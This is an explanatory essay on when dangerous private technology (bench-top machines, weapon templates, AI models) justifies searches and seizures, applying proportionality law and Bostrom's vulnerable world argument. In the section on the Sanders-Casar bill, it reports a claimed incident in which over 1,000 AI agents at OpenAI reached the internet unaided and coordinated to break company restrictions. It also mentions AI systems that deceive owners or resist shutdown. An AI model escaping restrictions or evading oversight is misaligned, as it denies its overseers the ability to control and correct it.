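# When dangerous technology in private hands justifies searches, inspections and seizures

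## The question and the four-step test

Private individuals can own, build or download things capable of killing many people. Governments respond with measures ranging from asking shops to check their customers to sending officers into homes. Officials and courts use the legal principle of proportionality to judge whether such a measure goes too far. They compare what the measure would achieve with what it would do to the people subject to it, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

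Suppose officials in a large city believe some homes contain a bench-top machine. Hobbyists use it for harmless work, but a capable person could use it to make a weapon that kills many people. Almost every owner is harmless, but nobody knows which ones are dangerous. The officials ask for the power to enter any home in the city to look for the machine.

That case is invented, but two American searches from 2026 show how little officials may know when they begin. On 31 January police in Las Vegas searched a house under a warrant after a tip that it contained a biological laboratory, and found refrigerators holding vials of unknown liquids (Newsday, 2026). Several visitors to the house had said they became "deathly ill", according to Lawfare, and its owner had run a similar unauthorised laboratory in California. The FBI shipped 1,266 samples for analysis, of which laboratory staff had tested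 15 when the Nevada Office of Emergency Management prepared its slides on the case. The local broadcaster KTNV reported that the results showed mostly parts for medical test kits, plus some old influenza samples that nobody had engineered. But the FBI also said that poor storage had degraded many of the materials and limited what it could identify. Federal prosecutors charged the property manager with illegal possession of a gun and then dropped the case, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation*.

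In Irvine, California, that February, a maintenance worker saw laboratory equipment in a family's garage and called the authorities. FBI crews went in wearing full protective suits. The equipment belonged to a 17-year-old biology student, and the family could not go home for days, according to ABC7's *Hazmat response in Irvine is tied to same teen* (2026). In July a caller reported a chemical odour at the family's new house a few streets away. The police and the FBI came back, and the family had to leave again. The family's lawyer said in *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again* (2026) that prosecutors never charged the student and that anyone can buy the chemicals.

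In both places officers had individual suspicion, meaning evidence that points to a particular person or place rather than a whole group. Somebody had fallen ill, or had seen or smelled something. The officials in the invented city have no such evidence, which makes their request much harder to judge.

### Four forms of dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is the practical ability to cause serious harm that comes with holding an object, a file, a machine or an AI model. Private possession means holding or controlling such an item in a home, workshop or small laboratory, or on a personal computer, whether or not the holder uses it. The item's form largely determines what a search could accomplish.

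A finished object, such as a firearm, an explosive charge or a vial of a dangerous virus, can cause harm with little or no further work, so seizing it removes the capability, at least from that holder. Seizure is less effective against instructions, such as a design file, because they are easy to copy. Taking one laptop leaves every other copy in place, and officers cannot seize what a person has memorised.

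General-purpose machines, such as machine tools or DNA synthesisers, are dangerous only because of what their owners can make with them. They are the clearest examples of dual-use items, which have both lawful and harmful uses. An inspector who finds one learns that someone could use it to cause harm, but very little about whether anyone intends to.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, and copies spread as easily as those of any other file. Like a machine, an AI model can also do work for its holder, answering questions and adapting its help to the problem at hand. Large models need a lot of computing hardware, which is easier to trace than the model itself because it is bulky and expensive. A common unit for that hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

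In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expected secrecy to fail because other scientists would rediscover the idea, and confiscation to fail because people would hide these household materials before the authorities could collect them. States would resort to savage penalties for possession, paid informants, continuous digital monitoring and frequent police raids on private quarters. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, order breaks down altogether. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce, so governments can guard that material without searching every home. Much of the argument about newer technologies is over whether they also depend on a scarce ingredient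 or supplier that officials can monitor instead of monitoring everybody.

### Possessing, making, supplying and using

A person can possess an item without ever making it, supplying it to others or using it. Making an item shows some skill and usually some purpose. Supplying it increases the number of holders, and a website can supply a file to thousands of people in an afternoon, but only use does the damage. The whole attraction of a ban on possession is that it applies at the earliest of these points, before anyone is hurt, though it also applies to a great many people who would never have hurt anyone.

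The best-known form of the proportionality test comes from a Canadian case about whether possessing a drug shows an intention to supply it. In 1981 police in London, Ontario, found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash, according to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow. Prosecutors charged him with possession for the purpose of trafficking. Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, a court that found possession would presume the intention to traffic unless the accused disproved it. The Supreme Court of Canada thought it irrational to infer that intention from a very small quantity. On 28 February 1986 it declared section 8 to be of no force, according to its *Case information* page.

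The reasoning also applies to more dangerous things, but only up to a point. Possessing a hobbyist's machine is almost no evidence of what the owner intends, while possessing a working bomb is strong evidence. A bomb may also be too dangerous to leave in a flat whatever its owner intends.

### The ladder of measures

Intrusive enforcement means official entry, search, inspection, monitoring or seizure in a private place or on a private device. Several measures stop short of it. The table lists measures roughly from lightest to heaviest.

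| Measure | What happens | What a harmless holder bears |
|---|---|---|
| Seller checks | The seller or host screens the customer before handing the item over | Questions, delay, sometimes a refusal |
| Registration | The holder tells an authority what they have and where | An entry in a government record |
| Licence with inspection | An authority approves the holder in advance and visits afterwards | Fees, conditions and periodic visits |
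| Remote monitoring | Software, sensors or network records show officials how the holder uses the item | Continuous observation |
| Search on individual suspicion | Officers enter a place because evidence points to it | A deep intrusion that few households ever face |
| Search without individual suspicion | Officers enter homes across an area or category, or at random | Entry into many homes where nothing is wrong |
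| Seizure | Officers take the item away | Loss of the property and of its lawful uses |

Seller checks are checks on whoever sells, hosts or releases a capability, made before it reaches a private holder. Bostrom's milder proposals for biology are near this end of the ladder. He suggested licences to discourage do-it-yourself biological work, background checks for staff in some laboratories, and a few closely monitored firms that would make DNA to order, so that people need not own the machines. He thought such steps would partly protect against a limited set of dangers. He argued that a civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to handle every technology that might let an individual commit mass killing, which is far more intrusive than anything in this table.

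The order is only rough because intrusion varies in both depth and breadth, and a measure can be high in one but low in the other. A warranted search severely disrupts one household, as the Irvine family found, but leaves the rest of the city unaffected. Remote monitoring puts every owner under observation, though it may never disturb any of them. Seizure can follow from any of the other measures, and taking one dangerous object from one person may be far less intrusive overall than registering a million harmless ones.

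### The four steps

A measure must pass all four parts of the proportionality test. The legal scholar Benedikt Pirker lists them in their classic order: legitimate objective, suitability, necessity, and proportionality in the strict sense (more plainly, "balance").

The first step is to check that the aim is legitimate. Preventing a massacre with the bench-top machine is a good enough reason to limit people's privacy, but sparing officials some paperwork is not. Although most proposals pass this step easily, a carelessly worded aim spoils the later ones. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains that Canadian courts want the aim to be specific and do not accept a description of the means. "To remove the machines from private homes" describes a means, and if that is the aim, house searches look necessary by definition. "To prevent deaths from weapons made with the machines" leaves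 room to ask whether something else would prevent them too.

A measure is suitable if it would reduce the danger. A power to search homes is unsuitable if officers who found the machine could not tell whether it was dangerous. Canadian courts call this step "rational connection" and have described it as "not particularly onerous". A government need only show it is reasonable to suppose that the measure may further its goal. That low standard is defensible for judges, who hesitate to second-guess a legislature on disputed evidence. But it is a poor standard for legislators deciding whether to create the power, because if they also rely on it, nobody checks whether the searches work.

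The third step, necessity, is to check whether a less intrusive measure would reduce the danger as well. If only a handful of firms sell the machine and they could screen every buyer, searching homes is probably unnecessary. The main difficulty is deciding how effective the alternative must be. The Department of Justice Canada notes that a government does not have to accept a weaker alternative, but an alternative can qualify without matching the chosen measure exactly if it achieves the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The standard in the Oakes judgment was to impair the right "as little as possible". According to Simon Fraser University's summary, the court relaxed this within months, allowing a reasonable margin instead of requiring a precise line.

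A measure passes the fourth step, balance, if the danger it averts outweighs the harm it does. Searches that work and have no gentler alternative still fail if they would put whole districts through dawn raids to avert a remote and modest danger. The worse the effects on people, the more important the objective has to be. In the Canadian scheme, only this step takes full account of how badly the measure hurts the people it affects, since the other steps all concern its purpose. Courts seldom decide a case on balance. The Department of Justice Canada counts a single Supreme Court decision, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which a measure passed the first three steps and failed the last. Officials have less reason to be reluctant to use this step, because weighing public benefits against private burdens is their ordinary work.

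The state must prove that its limit on a right is justified. In Canada the standard is the balance of probabilities, and the government normally needs cogent evidence to meet it. Where scientific evidence is inconclusive or impossible to obtain, reason and logic may suffice. This exception will often matter for dangerous technology, because there are usually no past cases of the feared catastrophe to count.

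### Where the test comes from and where it binds

The test grew out of limits on the police. In 1882, in the Kreuzberg case, the Prussian Higher Administrative Court struck down a Berlin police order that restricted building to protect the view of a monument. Prussian administrative judges later examined whether police measures went further than necessary. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later said that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons, a phrase German lawyers still repeat. The principle spread from police law to German constitutional law and then well beyond Germany. European Union courts use the same elements, though the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* describes their scrutiny as looser than that of German courts.

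In Canada, the test binds governments through section 1 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which permits only "reasonable limits" that the state can justify. Canadian courts have applied their version, the Oakes test, in more than 1,700 written decisions, according to LawNow.

In the member states of the Council of Europe, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The text, reproduced in the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Article 8 of the ECHR*, allows a public authority to interfere only in accordance with the law and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety or preventing crime. A lawful measure with a good purpose can still violate the article. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, police had kept the DNA samples and fingerprints of people who were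 later acquitted or had their charges dropped. The retention was lawful and served to prevent crime, but the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate because it was a blanket rule with no exceptions for people who had been cleared. A power to search every home in a city would also be a blanket rule, and a much more intrusive one. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life* concludes that officials should ask themselves the same questions as the Court before they act.

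Unlike Canada's Charter, the US Bill of Rights has no general clause on justified limits. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only on probable cause, so courts mainly ask whether a particular search was reasonable. Searching a home ordinarily requires a warrant based on evidence about that home, with exceptions that the courts have defined case by case. In some settings American judges do weigh the government's need against the intrusion, much as a European court would at the balancing step. But they don't apply a separate necessity step. The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to hold that only the least intrusive search can be reasonable. An American court might therefore uphold an inspection scheme that a European court would reject because a less intrusive one was available. But American law can also be the stricter of the two when officers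 want to enter homes without individual suspicion, because it has a strong presumption in favour of a warrant.

### The order of the judgement

Someone assessing a proposed power has to take these questions in a practical order. The first step is to define the prohibited item, because nobody can count or search for something undefined. The assessor then estimates the danger from widespread possession, which determines how important the aim is. Suitability comes next and depends on whether searches would find the item. The harms of searching and surveillance belong to the balance, but the assessor needs to estimate them early to judge which of two measures is less intrusive. To test necessity, the assessor compares searches with controls on the sale of materials and machines and with controls on AI models and chips. If there is still a case for entering homes, the grounds and safeguards determine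 who may enter, on what evidence and with whose permission. Only then can the assessor weigh the danger the power would avert against the harm it would do even with good safeguards.

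## Defining what may not be possessed

Whoever drafts a ban on possession has to define exactly what it covers. The definition determines who breaks the law by owning something and what counts as evidence against them. So even before a judge or other safeguard is involved, it limits how many innocent people a search power can reach.

Invented numbers for the city with the bench-top machine illustrate how much depends on the wording of the definition. The city has one million homes, and 10,000 of them contain the machine as its manufacturer sells it. Ten people, each in a different home, intend to make a weapon. Eight of them own the standard model and two have built their own equivalent. A thousand homes have a machine that runs above a certain output, and six of the ten people live in those homes. Twenty homes have a machine altered to suit weapon-making. Five of these machines belong to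 people who intend to make a weapon, and the other 15 belong to people who bought second-hand without knowing about the alteration or who study the danger for a living.

| What the law prohibits | Homes covered | Harmless owners covered | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard model, by name | 10,000 | 9,992 | 2 of 10 |
| Any machine above the output limit | 1,000 | 994 | 4 of 10 |
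| Any machine made or altered to produce weapons | 20 | 15 | 5 of 10 |
| Any machine whose owner intends to make a weapon | 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The definition in the last row is hard for an officer to apply, because nobody can see an intention by looking at a machine. The narrower definitions also protect harmless owners from conviction more reliably than from searches. If officers didn't know where the 20 altered machines were, they would have to examine all 10,000 standard ones to find them, and without sales records they would have to start with a million homes.

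A narrow definition does keep officers out of homes when the law requires individual suspicion. If the city bans the standard model, a sales receipt is evidence of a crime and could support a warrant to search any of 10,000 households. If it bans only altered machines, the receipt is almost no evidence that the buyer broke the law.

### Four ways to draw the line

A definition by purpose covers things made or altered to do harm. It excludes most dual-use items, such as kitchen knives, but it also misses an attacker who uses an ordinary product as sold. Purpose can also be hard to infer from an object, because an owner might make the same alteration for a weapon or for a hobby. Police in England and Wales will soon face this difficulty with electronic devices for stealing cars and with SIM farms, which hold many phone cards at once and which fraudsters use to send bulk messages. The law firm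 DWF notes in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that officers will need clarity on how to identify the prohibited articles.

A ban that lists items by name is usually the easiest kind to obey and enforce, because owners can check whether they have a listed item and officers can recognise it. But lists go out of date. The US federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and described others by their features, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without those features. Listing a dual-use item also covers many harmless people, as the top row of the table shows.

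Drafters can instead set a measured threshold, such as a quantity, a concentration or a level of power. For AI, they usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Of two bills in the present US Congress, the pause on advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 would apply from 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The other, Senate bill S. 2938, applies above 10^26, ten times as many, according to the legislative summary site Congress Docket. Both numbers are only proxies for danger, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can come to do what only models above it could do before. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could then propose a new definition for Congress to approve. It is also impossible to tell from a downloaded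 file how many operations went into training the model, so a private holder has to trust whatever the developer disclosed.

An offence that depends on the holder's intent is the least likely to catch harmless people. Under Britain's new offence for those who run or moderate websites used for child sexual abuse, the prosecution must show that the accused intended to facilitate abuse, so a provider whose customers misuse its service without its knowledge is not guilty. But intent is hard to prove, and the proof may come too late. The evidence usually comes from messages, search histories and notes, so a legislature that chooses this test to protect people's homes from searches may find that investigators ask for access to their communications.

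### Things "made or adapted" for abuse

In 2026, the UK Parliament defined a class of prohibited AI models by their purpose, covering those customised to produce images of child sexual abuse. The images were already illegal in the UK, but the models were not. Offenders further train ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found one anonymous webpage with links to models featuring 128 named victims.

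Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating these images or facilitating their creation. The next two sections create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it covers a model's parameters on a hard drive as well as a website that runs the model for customers.

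Prosecutors don't have to show that the holder ever made an image, or meant to. The relevant purpose is the one for which someone, possibly a stranger to the holder, made or adapted the generator. Parliament added a defence for people who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and another for people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Further defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and work to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

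The accused must prove each of these. Internet companies have firmer protection, because a provider that merely carries a customer's data commits no offence, and neither does a host that did not know what it was storing and removed it promptly once it found out.

The burden on the accused resembles the one that Canada's Supreme Court struck down in the Oakes case. The British version is easier to defend because prosecutors must first prove that the thing is a generator, and hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own one. But people download large collections of models without opening every file. Someone who acquired a generator this way would have to prove that they didn't know they had it and had no reason to suspect it.

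The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 72 did not come into force when the Act received royal assent, and the official text still marked it as prospective in August 2026.

Ministers say that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse. Section 72 does not contain the words "optimise" or "specifically". The phrase "made or adapted for use" protects the developer of a general image model, because such a model might produce an abuse image without anyone having built it to do so. "Facilitating" is a looser word, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers a tool that removes the safety filters from image models, which some people want for lawful adult material and others for abuse.

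People who test models for safety also have a problem, since they may need to possess a generator to find out what it can do. The Act lets the Secretary of State authorise relevant organisations to possess generators for testing, but an independent researcher would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence and prove that it applies.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar difficulty in 2009. Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes people who prepare computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Several people who worked with such programs, including the manager of a security company and a university lecturer, complained that the section exposed them to prosecution. Security professionals test networks with many of the same tools intruders use to break into them.

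The court dismissed the complaints on 18 May 2009, but its reasoning gave the complainants much of what they wanted. It held that a program falls under the section only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing such crimes. That intention must also be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. The section therefore does not cover dual-use tools that are merely suitable for crime. The judges added that professionals who obtain real malware to test a client's system, with the client's consent, do not intend to prepare a crime.

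If British courts read "made or adapted for use" in the same way, section 72 will not cover general image models. In the invented city, the same reading would exempt nearly all the hobbyists, but also the five dangerous people whose machines are unaltered.

Britain instead defines its offence on templates for 3D-printed guns by naming the item. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament on 15 January 2026 that the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 will make it an offence to possess or supply such templates "when commenced", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Firearms* (2026). The offence was not yet in force at that date. A printed gun already counts as a firearm under the Firearms Act 1968, so the new offence extends the law from the weapon to the instructions for making it.

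Jones described the offence by the item possessed and did not mention intent. For a file that anyone can copy, intent matters more than how the law describes the file. If possession alone were enough, a journalist or a curious teenager who saved a template would be as guilty as a gang's armourer. Drafters can distinguish them by also requiring circumstances that point to criminal use, though prosecutors then have more to prove. Jones also said that official crime statistics do not count offences with 3D-printed guns separately, so it is difficult to say whether the danger is great enough to justify an offence based on possession alone.

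### A ban on what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, is far wider than either British offence. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause work on advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

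The summary covers only developing and deploying such systems. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill itself, S. 5493, would also forbid anyone to possess or fund a system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Two of these are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Casar gave more examples in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026): helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

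A ban on development and deployment would fall mainly on companies, but a ban on possession could reach anyone who keeps an open-weight model on a home computer. A citizen who read only the sponsors' summary would not know this.

The sponsors argue that the companies are losing control of what they build. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes an incident, revealed in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their systems outran their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep that promise. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully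 developing nuclear weapons. Some people in the industry support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who argued that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Schlangen objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, whether or not it has done any harm. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is very open-ended. He also points out that the sponsors have said today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own account the bill would already outlaw systems that the leading companies have built.

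He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows of a risk and takes it anyway. Somebody who downloads a strong coding model, aware that it might be good at hacking, could fit that description without wishing anybody harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a milder critic, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

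The German judges held that a tool's suitability for crime was not enough to prohibit it, while the American bill would make capability the only test. The difference is defensible. A hacking tool does what its user wants, so the user's purpose is a fair guide to the danger. But an AI system that may deceive its owner or resist being shut down could be dangerous even if its owner means well.

A lawyer's forum post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, gives similar grounds for liability without proof of intent, noting that product safety law and export controls already penalise risky conditions before anything goes wrong. But it also argues that a ban must name concrete precursors and crisp thresholds, as nuclear treaties did, because nobody can enforce a ban on whatever might lead to human extinction. The bill only partly meets that standard. A list of six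 traits is more concrete than "disempowerment of humanity", but "greatly accelerate" is hardly a crisp threshold, and a private owner has no practical way to test for it.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress. If its drafters reuse the word "possess", they will need to explain what a household must check before downloading a model.

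Another American proposal defined the prohibited technology by country of origin. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit, among other things, importing AI technology developed in China. Because a download can count as an import, commentators warned that the bill might expose people to prosecution for downloading DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Origin is easier to establish than capability, but it is a poor guide to danger, because the import ban would cover a weak Chinese model but not a much stronger American one.

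### Limits set by American courts

American courts have been willing to strike down a possession offence when the item is something people read or watch. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police with a warrant to search Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found reels of film in a desk drawer. Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what he may read or watch.

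Georgia argued that it needed the ban on possession because it is hard to prove that someone intends to distribute obscene films. The court was not persuaded that this difficulty existed, and said that it would not justify the intrusion even if it did. Governments make a similar argument for many possession offences. But the court also said that its ruling did not affect laws against possessing narcotics, firearms or stolen goods, so *Stanley* would not help the owner of the bench-top machine.

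In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish the private possession of child pornography. Ohio wanted to protect children by shrinking the market for the images and encouraging owners to destroy a permanent record of abuse. In *Stanley v. Georgia*, by contrast, the state had tried to protect the owner's mind from bad ideas. The justices still sent Osborne's case back for a new trial because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what it had to find. Together, the two cases suggest that an American ban on possessing information must aim to prevent harm to someone other than the holder.

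In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using an AI image generator to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist, and of sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures at home. He relied on *Stanley* because the charge did not depend on the abuse of any real child. He let the production and distribution charges stand. The government appealed the dismissal to the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Peterson's ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that prosecutors may be able to charge someone with making or sending a file even when they cannot charge them with keeping it.

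The courts in these cases did not decide whether a weapon design or an AI model is more like a film or a firearm. A model trained on photographs of a real victim seems close to *Osborne*. A general-purpose model is both a working tool and a file of information, and American courts would have to decide which matters more.

### Punishing possession before any harm

Ordinary criminal law already punishes attempts, which is early enough for most crimes but may be too late for a weapon that could kill thousands, because an attacker who has the finished weapon might need only minutes to use it. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. A ban on possession gives police a lawful reason to act while the weapon is still in storage, and prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to use it. When the item has almost no lawful use, the ban restricts other people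 very little.

The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept in *Preventive Justice* (2014) that the state has a duty to prevent harm, but they object to convicting people for what they or others might do later. An owner who has not yet hurt anyone can still decide not to, and a court that punishes the owner then is treating them as a hazard rather than as a person who can choose. Ashworth and Zedner also worry about offences so broad that police and prosecutors decide which of the many technically guilty people to pursue. They generally want such offences to require proof that the accused intended the harm.

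The objection is very hard to answer when applied to the bench-top machine. A ban on the standard model would make criminals of 9,992 people who plan no harm, to reach the eight who do. The objection is weaker against a ban on possessing a live virus or a bomb, because an accident or a theft could kill the neighbours, so the law is punishing people for a danger that already exists.

Sanders and Casar in effect want to put advanced AI in the same class as the virus. They would be right if a system could escape its owner's control and do serious damage. But the OpenAI incident they cite involved more than a thousand agents running inside a leading company, so it provides little evidence about the danger from a single model on a home computer. To justify a ban on private possession, they would need evidence about the models that individuals can run.

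Legislators can meet part of the objection by separating seizure from punishment. They could let officers seize an altered machine from an innocent buyer, with compensation and no charge, and reserve prison for owners who knew what they had or meant to use it. Innocent owners would no longer risk conviction, but officers would still have to search their homes to find the machines.

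## Estimating the danger from widespread possession

Once the drafters have defined the prohibited item, somebody has to estimate how much harm its owners are likely to do. The answer determines how much intrusion the aim could ever justify. The estimate is a product of four numbers:

expected harm per year = number of holders × yearly chance that a holder attempts misuse × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

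A hypothetical country has 10 million homes, 10,000 of which contain the bench-top machine. Each year, one owner in 10,000 tries to make a weapon with it. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills 1,000 people. On average, the country can expect one attempt a year and one success every ten years, or 100 deaths a year.

In about nine years out of ten nobody would die, and in the other year about 1,000 people would, so no single year would look like that average. An official who judged the machine by last year's deaths would usually conclude that it was harmless.

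This multiplication also obscures differences between owners. Removing half the machines would halve the expected deaths only if dangerous owners gave theirs up as readily as everyone else, and they would probably be the last to do so. Similarly, the chance of success has to be estimated for the people who would attempt an attack, who may be more or less skilled than the typical hobbyist.

### The chance of an attempt

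Sales records can show roughly how many people own a machine, and engineers can estimate what a weapon would do. The chance that an owner attempts misuse is much harder to estimate because there are few cases to learn from. The table shows what happens to the invented country if officials misjudge that chance by a factor of a hundred.

| Yearly chance that an owner attempts misuse | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Expected deaths a year |
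|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |

Even a compulsory register might be hard to defend if widespread possession of a technology caused one death a year, but many people would accept a search of their own home if it caused 10,000.

Experience can rule out some of these rates. If the machine had been on sale for ten years, the bottom row would imply about 100 successful attacks, which nobody could have missed. But ten years without a successful attack would be only weak evidence about which of the other two rows is right, because even at the middle rate the chance of such a decade is more than one in three. Failed attempts would be more informative, since the middle row implies about ten of them, but failures in private may never be discovered. A newly released machine has no record at all.

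Real estimates vary at least as widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The question also covered laboratory accidents, so the answers are not estimates of deliberate misuse alone.

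An assessor who reports only the middle estimate of the danger hides how widely the estimates vary. It is more honest to ask whether the proposed power would be justified at the low estimate as well as the high one. If it would be justified only at the high estimate, the case for it depends on a guess about how often people attempt mass murder, and legislators ought to know that.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world argument

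Bostrom considers an extreme case in which almost anybody could possess the technology and the harm is enormous. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

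Bostrom's argument starts from the premise that some future discovery could make mass destruction easy. He illustrates this with "easy nukes", imagined bombs made of glass, metal and a battery. A technology that is somewhat harder to use can still be dangerous enough if each use does more damage. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same five people could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

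The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. The history of nuclear weapons supports his view, since only nine states have them and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom replies that this was luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need material so difficult to produce. A single bad discovery would be enough to make mass destruction easy, whatever the general trend. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how probable such a discovery is.

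Governments might also avoid the discovery by discouraging the most dangerous research. Bostrom favours this, and would like protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones. But he expects it mainly to delay the discovery, because halting invention everywhere is unrealistic and would be a disaster.

The next premise is that somebody would use such a weapon. Bostrom calls the people who would do so even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Some would act from hatred or delusion, and others just to see what would happen.

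The best objection to this premise is that people can already do terrible things and very rarely do. Terrorists with political goals may hold back because mass death would not get them what they want. People who want mass death for its own sake are fewer, and may be too isolated or incompetent to achieve it. But Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Incompetence also protects us only while the weapon is hard to make, and under the first premise that will change.

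Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of would-be attackers would help surprisingly little. In the invented country, halving the attempts halves the expected deaths. But nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or 100,000 to devastate civilisation. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers would change the outcome in only a narrow range of cases. He suggests it might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

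His one-in-a-million figure is also a useful check on the example of the invented country. The figure counts people and the table counts attempts per year, but even if every such person made an attempt every year, a random group of 10,000 owners would belong in the top row. To use the middle row, officials would need some reason to think owners are about a hundred times more dangerous than the general public, perhaps because people who want a weapon seek out the machine.

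Bostrom's third premise is that present-day policing could not stop these people, because punishment would not deter them and no state can watch its citizens closely enough to interrupt every attack in preparation. Critics can answer that police don't need to watch everyone if the weapon depends on something scarce, and that the absence of catastrophes so far may mean existing controls work better than they appear to. Bostrom agrees that restricting materials is an excellent defence against some threats, but not against threats like easy nukes. An assessor can often settle the disagreement for a particular technology by finding out what an attacker would have to buy.

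These premises make up Bostrom's case for preventive policing through worldwide surveillance. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. He adds that the savings from reduced crime might exceed the cost. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate, and it leaves out the harm of living under observation.

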